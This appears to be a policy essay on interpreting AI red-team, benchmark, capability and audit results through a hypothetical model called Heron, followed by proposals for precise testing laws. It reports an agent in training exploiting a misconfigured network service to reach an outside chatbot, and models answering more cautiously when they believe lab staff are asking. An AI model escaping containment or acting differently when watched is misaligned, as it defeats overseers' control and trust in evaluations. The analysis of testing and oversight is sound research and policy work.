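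Real counts are just as hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an exercise in Virginia, part of a NIST programme, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems in two days. If they worked eight hours a day, they found one every 4.6 person-hours, about seven times as fast as Heron's testers. This doesn't show that Heron is seven times safer, because the two groups attacked different systems and may have counted different things as a break. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of this kind.

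Heron's red team could have roughly estimated how many failures it missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second, and the same method works for failures. Suppose the 20 testers had worked as two separate teams, and team A found eight failures while team B found seven, including three that A also found. Together they found 12 different failures. Team B found three-eighths of A's failures. If it found the same share of all Heron's failures, there were about 19 in total (7 ÷ ⅜), and both teams missed about seven.

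Now suppose the teams had found ten and nine failures, with seven in common. The total is again 12, but the estimate is about 13, so only about one failure remains to be found. Both estimates are rough and probably too low, because a failure that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other. Still, a report that recorded which team found which failures would be much more useful than one that gave only the total.

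### A benchmark score read as resistance to attackers

By the rule of three, Heron's perfect score puts an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, or 30,000 failures in ten million similar requests. The next table shows the chance that Heron would get a perfect score at different possible failure rates.

| True failure rate on such requests | Chance of a perfect score on 1,000 | Failures in ten million such requests |
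|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1,000 |

If the prompts are independent, the benchmark practically rules out a failure rate of 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur 2026) uses results like this to defend safety benchmarks against the complaint that they are worthless, because seeing no failures is strong evidence that failures aren't common. But the benchmark is poor at distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Kaur also considers an undecided regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator would need about 9,200 prompts without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

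The prompts may not be independent, either. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. Suppose Heron's 1,000 prompts came from 40 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. The upper bound rises to about 1%, or 100,000 failures in ten million. Kaur cautions that the correction is approximate, though it certainly raises the bound.

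Few of Heron's users ask for help with hacking. If one request in 1,000 does, ten million requests include 10,000 about hacking, and the original 0.3% bound allows at most about 30 failures among them.

None of these figures accounts for attackers. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak that makes Heron answer anything, and 100 of the 10,000 requests use it. All 100 succeed, but Heron's benchmark score is still perfect because none of the test prompts contained the jailbreak. Kaur makes the more general argument that a model's failures could all be on inputs that users send constantly but the test almost never includes. Without some assumption about how test inputs relate to what users send, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on failures in use. Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs the test left out.

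Kaur also found that the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. This shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use, but not how far they are from real attacks, since there seems to be no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

Developers can learn more from a clean benchmark by asking each question many times. A prompt that Heron refuses once may still produce a harmful answer one time in 500. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these small probabilities and used the highest ones to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method would help Heron's developer with the problem of scale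 but not much with the jailbreak, because it assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

A model's answers may also depend a little on who seems to be asking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports on research by Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but they could slightly improve a model's score on a refusal benchmark run by its own developer.

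To measure how well Heron resists attack, the developer needs people to attack it. Each of an attacker's 100 prompts builds on the last, so Kaur proposes counting the whole campaign as one trial rather than 100, and having other people start from scratch. If 20 new testers separately attacked the repaired Heron and all failed, the upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would get through would be about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 testers, all of whom failed.

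The strength of a failed campaign as evidence also depends on how well the testers can tell a weak model from a strong one. Suppose campaigns like theirs break 90% of weakly protected models and 10% of well-protected ones. A campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against a well-protected model as against a weakly protected one. If they instead break 85% of well-protected models, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Customers of a red-team firm that advertises a 90% success rate therefore also need to know how often it breaks well-protected models.

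### A low capability score read as proof of inability

If Heron's developer had published after the first round, its report would have looked conclusive. The score was 38%, with a 95% margin of error of about five points, so even the top of the range, 43%, was well below the threshold. But the report would have been wrong, because the second team reached 56% with the same model.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers chose, not for poor tools. Poor tools lower the score on every set of tasks, so testing Heron on 4,000 tasks with the first team's setup would only have produced a more precise underestimate.

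A jump of this size is plausible. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which better elicitation made much more difference on some agentic tasks than switching model versions. The paper treats a capability score reported without its elicitation conditions as a statement about a test setup. On that view, Heron's first-round result should be reported as "38% with these tools and this budget".

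People can make the same mistake with the second score. A third team might get Heron to solve some of the 44% of tasks it failed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish each capability score as a lower bound and disclose the test conditions, and that independent groups have enough money and computing power to try to beat it. It also concedes that the elicitation gap is the best argument for restricting access to a model. If a developer can't tell how well others could get Heron to perform, limiting who can use it is a reasonable precaution.

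### A safeguard result read as absence of capability

Heron refused all 1,000 plainly worded requests for help with hacking when its safeguards were on, and it can solve more than half of a set of hacking tasks when they are off. Both results are correct. The first test measured how the product responds to such requests, and the second measured what the model is able to do.

Heron's refusals are very weak evidence that it is bad at hacking, though someone who saw only the refusals might conclude that. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that Heron can do serious hacking at 30%. A model that can't is certain to get a perfect score, because it has no usable help to give. If a capable model with good safeguards gets a perfect score nine times in ten, Heron's perfect score lowers the reader's estimate from 30% to 28%.

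A developer can also make this mistake inside the capability evaluation by leaving the safeguards on. If Heron had refused 300 of the 400 tasks, it could have scored at most 25%, however skilled it was. Some developers commit in writing to guard against this, including one whose framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that testers will use elicitation to "overcome model refusals". The reviewers gave the framework half marks on elicitation, partly because the developer didn't explain whether its testers would try as hard as a real attacker.

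The difference matters because people may have access to the model's capability without its safeguards. Someone who steals Heron's weights can train the refusals away, and the developer's own staff may be using a version that never had them.

### A clean compliance audit read as a safe model

Heron's auditor found that the developer had tested the model, recorded that it crossed the 50% threshold and added safeguards, as its framework requires. If the framework had set the threshold at 60%, Heron's 56% result would have fallen below it and the developer would not have had to add safeguards. The auditor would still have found that the developer followed its framework, even though the same model would have had less protection around it.

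Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, much as the FRONTIER Act separates its auditor from its assessor. They support compliance reviews but warn that inaccurate ones could create a false sense of security. An accurate review can also create one if readers mistake it for an adequacy review. Heron's framework calls for "extra safeguards" without stating how well they must work, so the auditor could confirm that they exist but would have no basis for calling them sufficient.

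Many real frameworks would leave an auditor in a similar position. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the leading companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It found that their frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

The amount of work behind a clean result varies too. In the minimalist version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm would look at organisation charts and public documents, and the company would announce only that a review had taken place. In the comprehensive version, accountants and technical experts would also examine internal reports, interview staff and look at the company's technical systems, and the public would get a summary. Heron's developer could put "independently reviewed" on its website after either review. Brundage and colleagues proposed their assurance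 levels partly so that readers could tell such reviews apart.

Journalists sometimes make the same mistake. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) said that the Illinois law forces the largest AI companies to prove their most powerful systems are safe before release, but Heron's developer could pass the required audit without proving that Heron is safe.

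The White House was similarly loose in describing the accord it reached with AI companies in September 2026. It said the companies would hire auditors to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) says the accord itself calls for outsiders to assess whether the companies' controls work, and objects that it doesn't define who is qualified or what counts as independent. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but Desai's warning that customers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement is hard to dispute.

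### A red-team success read as likely harm

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that all 12 of Heron's failures are likely to cause serious harm. A successful red-team attack proves that a failure is possible, but how likely it is to hurt anyone depends on facts that red-teamers don't collect.

Suppose 100 criminals a year try to use Heron in a real attack, one in ten gets past its safeguards, and one in ten of those succeeds only because of Heron's help. The result is one extra successful attack a year. If 10,000 criminals try, the result is 100 extra attacks. The red-team report would be the same in both cases. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that, for harm a model might do on its own initiative, testers also need to know how likely it is to use its abilities.

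Some red-teaming successes aren't dangerous. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes a NIST pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations. In one task, red-teamers succeeded if they got an application to reveal the plot of a television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information, or to withhold harmless information. These successes are evidence about how well the guardrails work, and nobody should count them as injuries.

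Heron's 12 findings could include a hacking tutorial that anyone can find with a search engine. The developer should still fix that failure, since the same trick may get the model to produce something worse. But the law the Illinois General Assembly passed, for example, excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk if people can already get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

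A single failure can even be evidence of a lower failure rate. Suppose Heron had failed one of its 1,000 benchmark prompts, and the developer wanted to know whether its true failure rate was 1% or 0.5%. We would expect about ten failures at 1% and about five at 0.5%. Exactly one failure is about 77 times as likely at 0.5%, so the result supports the lower rate. It also proves that Heron can fail, which may be all that matters if the failure is catastrophic.

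The 56% score came from a version of Heron with no safeguards, working on practice tasks, so it doesn't mean that a customer can use the model to break into 56% of companies.

### Reading the four reports together

Together, the reports support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Heron is highly capable at hacking, and its safeguards are the main thing that stops criminals from using it for that. The safeguards block nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. Skilled testers found 12 ways past them in 400 hours, and the developer closed those 12, but nobody has measured how long a skilled attacker would need now. A cautious buyer or regulator should ask for that measurement before a bigger refusal benchmark or another audit of the same kind.

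The capability score also makes the red-team findings more important. If Heron had solved only 3% of the tasks after a serious effort, a gap in its refusals would mostly have been an embarrassment. It solved 56%, so each gap gives users access to real skill.

The audit can make the other three reports more believable if the auditor examined the records behind them, for instance to check that the red-team report includes every failure the developer had not fixed. But an audit of compliance with a framework includes such checks only if the framework, or the law behind the audit, makes them relevant.

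All of this assumes that the reports describe the same version of Heron, but the developer changed the product to fix the 12 failures. If it ran the refusal benchmark before the fixes, the perfect score belongs to an older version. The fixes may also have changed how the model answers ordinary requests.

Averaging the results into one safety score would be wrong. In the pilot, NIST (2025) rated each application's risk from 0 to 10, with separate scores for fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing, where people used it in realistic conditions. A travel planner scored 0.72 on fixed prompts, 2.88 in red-teaming and 2.36 in the field. A meal planner scored 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80. NIST warns against comparing one application with the other, but within each application the tests can be compared. The fixed prompts made the travel planner look safer than the other tests did, and the meal planner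 riskier. In these examples, NIST's combined score equals the highest of the three.

None of Heron's four reports shows how much harm the model will do once it is on sale, which is what most people would ask first. NIST defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, and the reports measure neither for any actual harm. NIST designed its field testing to help show whether, how often and for whom using a system leads to good or bad effects. A field trial of Heron with 2,000 ordinary volunteers could show whether it helps people write better software, but it would reveal little about the model's use in an attack on a power company, because probably none of the volunteers would be planning one.

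## Proposals for clearer testing requirements, and the case against fixing definitions

None of the four reports measured how long a skilled attacker would now need to get past Heron's safeguards. A law could have required the developer to find out, but lawmakers are more likely to write that "developers shall conduct red-teaming to ensure safety". That clause is invented, but it resembles the wording of several real texts, so it is useful for testing proposals to improve them. Some people would define "red-teaming". Others would have lawmakers state a goal and choose a test to suit it, keep the law broad and supervise companies closely, or require each developer to argue in writing that its system is safe.

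### Define the words

When NIST asked for advice on carrying out President Biden's executive order, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, replied for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a non-profit think tank. They asked NIST to define and distinguish the kinds of red-teaming, and described four:

- In-house stress testing, in which a company's own experts look for unwanted behaviour. Microsoft had 20 specialists explore GPT-4 and Bing, and more than 50 later joined weekly "sprints".
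- Third-party stress testing, in which outside specialists do the same. OpenAI paid 50 experts about $100 an hour to spend 10 to 40 hours each on GPT-4.
- Capture-the-flag events, in which a large crowd attempts set tasks. About 2,200 people took part at DEF CON, with 50 minutes each.
- Adversary simulation, in which skilled groups pursue a malicious goal as real attackers would. The RAND Corporation had 14 teams of three plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and eight experts judged the plans.

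RAND's exercise had a control group, so it was an uplift study as much as a red-team exercise. A legislator who wrote "red-teaming" into a law with RAND's exercise in mind could get a test that consists of typing prompts for 50 minutes. Experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop asked for better terminology and more standardized evaluations, according to Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP.

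The invented clause, with a definition put in, reads "developers shall conduct an open-ended adversarial search for failures to ensure safety." This makes the mistake easier to see, because a search for failures can't ensure safety. But two employees who tried a few prompts in one afternoon would still satisfy the clause. If it named adversary simulation instead, the minimum would be much higher, though a company could still run the exercise, find a serious problem and release the model anyway.

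Governments may also define the same thing differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties in California and the European Union, uses "systemic" risks to mean both what California calls catastrophic risks and what the EU calls systemic risks. A large company can cope with two sets of terms, but readers of its documents may not notice that it is combining them.

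An international technical standard could reconcile the definitions, and a standards body can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. AI companies want to help write it. OpenAI says it will work with other labs on industry-led standards, with or without government support. Their involvement would bring expertise that governments need, but it would also let companies help define the tests they have to pass.

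### State the goal, then choose the test

Bogen's scheme, which sorts tests by purpose, scope and independence, suggests that lawmakers should instead decide what they want to find out or change before they name a method.

In the invented clause, this means replacing "safety" with something narrower. If lawmakers fear that thieves will copy a model, they need a dangerous-capability evaluation with the safeguards off, because a thief can remove them. If they fear misuse by customers, they need people to attack the finished product. If they fear harms that nobody has thought of, they need exploratory red-teaming by a varied group. If they fear that managers ignore what their own testers find, an audit of the company's records will reveal more than another test of the model.

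CDT's advice for lawmakers, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), sets out eight factors that third-party assessment needs to be effective. It warns that a badly built scheme could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. All of these failures can occur even if every term is clearly defined. New York City's hiring law gives auditors an exact formula, but CDT says the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

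The same approach helps clarify "third-party". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, distinguishes between outsiders who use different methods to check a developer's safety conclusions and outsiders who supply expertise or staff the developer lacks. Both can be useful, but only the first kind tells the public whether to believe the developer. A developer could satisfy a law that requires "third-party red-teaming" with either kind.

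Choosing a goal doesn't guarantee that a good test for it exists. According to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to are notoriously difficult to build. Lawmakers may also find it harder to agree on a goal than on a word.

Testing can't meet some goals. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (November 2026) reported Bogen's view that outside testing alone won't make the most advanced models safe. If testing is meant to change what a company does, the law has to attach a consequence to the result.

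### Keep the law broad and supervise closely

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-developed argument against detailed requirements. A principle might say that the most advanced AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, especially when a regulator doesn't yet know which behaviour would best achieve its aim.

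Schuett and colleagues place requirements on a spectrum from principles to rules, and ask how specific each one should be and who should specify it. They recommend that lawmakers start mostly with principles and have regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them. Lawmakers should also urgently build up regulators' capacity, according to the paper. Requirements would become more detailed as knowledge improved.

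Recent events support their worry about fixed methods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from those failures and restored limited access. If a law had prescribed the older tests, complying with it would not have revealed the failures. Prescribed methods can also understate a model's abilities, as the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

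Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their argument for principles, and they accept that lawmakers who reject them might prefer more rules. One is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, which was true of nearly every government in 2024. By 2026, UK AISI was designing its own hacking tests and breaking safeguards that OpenAI had already tested heavily. A government with an institute like that can write fairly detailed requirements for cyber safeguards, though a state agency with a handful of staff probably can't. Another assumption, that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, still holds, and it explains why the proposal depends so heavily on supervision.

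California's SB 53 comes close to this model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": if governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave society exposed. SB 53 responds by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. According to the report, one of the main choices California still faces in implementing the law is how detailed companies' frameworks should be, and the state will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

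That last point is the weak part of the arrangement. A developer can comply with SB 53 while disclosing that no outsider tested its model, so California relies more on trust than on verification. Some of the report's contributors have since joined companies or agencies with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services. This doesn't undermine the report's argument, which is for more checking of companies.

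Supervisors can compare companies without fixing the definition of every term. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A regulator could publish a similar list and revise it every year.

Even people who favour broad laws should dislike the invented clause, because it fixes a method, red-teaming, which may go out of date, and barely defines its aim, safety. A good principle would specify the aim and leave the method open, for example by requiring a developer to keep the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack below a stated level and letting the developer choose the tests.

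### Make the developer argue its case

A safety case would require the developer to explain that choice. It starts with a main claim, such as "this system won't give criminals substantial help with hacking", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A refusal benchmark can support only the claim that the system refuses plainly worded requests. If nothing supports the claim that the system also withstands skilled attackers, the reviewer can see the gap.

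OpenAI has moved part of the way towards this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

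OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the details. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release.

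OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research it assumes that it can't yet count on a model's good behaviour, so it isolates and monitors the model. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's source code, and its behaviour matters much more. OpenAI therefore tests that behaviour before this stage begins, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions.

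An incident at OpenAI on September 20 shows why separating the claims is more informative than saying only that a company "tested its containment". An agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. This disproved the claim that models in training couldn't reach the internet. It supported the claim that monitors would notice, because they detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, so the incident doesn't support a claim that staff can intervene quickly. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people take to give the order, and has made the halt automatic when a monitor detects a connection to the internet.

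A serious weakness of safety cases is that the people writing them want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They had produced a lot of paperwork without looking hard for reasons they might be wrong.

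AI developers could easily repeat that mistake, so it matters who judges the case. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to end its leaders' power to override the advisory group. It also asks for measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce and a promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one.

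If the invented clause required a safety case, the developer would have to write down what its red-teaming was supposed to prove. Someone outside the company would still need the skill and power to reject the developer's answer.

### Rewriting the clause

A precise version can borrow from all of these proposals. The version below covers only customers who misuse a product for hacking, and its numbers are illustrative.

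> Before a developer releases a covered AI system, the Agency shall appoint two teams to attack the version intended for release, with its safeguards on. Each team shall work separately for up to 200 person-hours and record how many it takes to find a method that obtains usable help with at least half of a secret list of prohibited hacking requests. The Agency shall pay the teams from a levy on developers, and shall not appoint a team that has worked for the developer in the past year. The developer shall show the teams which safeguard blocked each attempt. The system fails if either team finds such a method in under 50 person-hours. The developer shall publish the result, the hours worked, the access given and the number of methods found, but shall disclose the methods only to the Agency. The developer may not release a system that fails until it has repaired the system and a new team has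 repeated the test.

Each part closes a loophole in the original clause, and each has a cost.

| Part | What the developer can no longer do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Object: the release version, safeguards on | Submit results from a different version | Big updates need new tests, and the result doesn't cover stolen models |
| Question: how long a break takes | Report that testing "went well" | Every other danger needs its own clause |
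| Method: two separate teams, secret requests | Hold a token exercise or train on the questions | The Agency has to write, check and guard the list |
| Tester: appointed and paid by the Agency | Pick a friendly firm | The Agency needs expert staff, and good teams are scarce |
| Access: sight of which safeguard worked | Make testers attack blindly | Engineering time, and a risk of leaks |
| Criterion: 50 person-hours | Decide afterwards what counts as passing | The number is partly arbitrary and will go out of date |
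| Publication: result, hours, access, number of methods | Hide a weak search behind a clean result | Attackers learn which products are easiest to break |
| Consequence: no release until a retest | Publish a bad result and carry on | Useful products arrive later |

The testers' pay is a minor expense. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid testers of GPT-4, 400 hours cost $40,000, which is 0.008% of a year's revenue for a large developer earning $500 million. A team of five would finish its 200 hours in one working week. Even if specialists charged ten times as much, their pay would be 0.08% of that revenue.

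Finding independent teams is harder. Ee and colleagues noted that outside teams need money and computing power but may lose their independence if the developer supplies these resources. They suggested public funding as one solution. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would have one body handle both accreditation and funding. The levy in the clause follows the same idea, but someone must still decide which teams are competent.

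The access this clause grants is useful only because the clause also gives the teams a question to answer and a standard to compare the answer with. Leading companies have promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful.

The criterion is the most contentious part. Yes-or-no criteria have advantages for auditors. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* cites a commenter who wanted audits to stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be held liable for false assurance. Without agreed standards, NTIA expects assessors to weigh several factors, which makes it more important that they disclose their scope and methods.

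But with a 50-hour threshold, GPT-5.6 would probably have failed at least once and reached the public later, because UK AISI sometimes needed only hours to jailbreak it. Legislators who wrote "ensure safety" may never have meant to delay one of the best products on the market. Setting a precise threshold requires them to decide whether to accept such delays.

It also guarantees less than the original, because passing shows only that a system held off two teams for 50 hours each. To cover theft, the law would need a separate capability evaluation, and perhaps an audit to confirm that the developer released the same version it submitted.

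### Does precision encourage box-ticking?

Schuett and colleagues say that specific rules lead to box-ticking, while Bogen blames vague terms for "checkbox compliance". Both can be right. If a law is vague, a company can choose the least demanding activity that fits the wording. Even if the law specifies the activity, the company may do it badly or focus only on the part that someone measures.

The rewritten clause reduces the second problem by requiring a measured outcome and letting the teams use any attack they like, so a developer can't pass by preparing for a prescribed one. This follows Ee and colleagues' advice that standards for dangerous-capability tests should specify outcomes, because rigid methods may soon become obsolete. A developer could still game the clause by making its system refuse almost any question about computers. Lawmakers could add a limit on refusals of harmless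 requests, but that would make the clause longer and give companies another number to aim at.

The numbers will go out of date fastest because attackers' tools keep improving. The legislature could therefore set in law what is tested, what question the test must answer, who does the testing, what is published and what consequence follows, and let the Agency update the number of hours and the list of requests every year. This would address much of the case for broad laws without letting developers decide what they have to prove.

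### Would definitions delay the law?

News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning what AI evaluators do. If they had to settle every term before requiring audits, they could spend a year on definitions while companies released several new generations of models.

Legislatures can pass a law and have an agency define the terms by a deadline, but the terms stay undefined until the agency acts. NIST took about nine months after Biden's order to publish its main guidance on generative AI. A temporary definition in the law would apply until the agency issued its own. Much of the rewritten clause also needs no definitions. For example, lawmakers can require a developer to publish how many hours its testers worked without settling what "red-teaming" means.

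The strongest argument for SB 53's approach is that a broad law that takes effect soon may be worth more than a precise one that never passes, provided it produces evidence for the next law. This argument applies much less to the invented clause, which doesn't require a developer to disclose anything.

### Do broad words hold coalitions together?

A legislator worried about discrimination and a legislator worried about bioweapons can both vote for a bill that requires "red-teaming" while imagining different tests. If the bill specified one test, it might lose the support of the legislator who wanted the other. Companies may also accept a requirement for "evaluation" more readily than a requirement for a test that could block a product.

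The disagreement continues after the vote, however. Regulators and courts may eventually settle it, but until they do, each company decides what the law requires and will often choose the reading that costs less to follow. Supporters who wanted the other test may not discover for years that they didn't get it.

Illinois offers some evidence that a bill can set precise requirements without losing its supporters. Its law sets detailed rules for the audit and the auditor's report, yet only five legislators voted against it. But the law lets developers set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Legislators may find it much easier to agree on who checks a company than on how much danger to allow.
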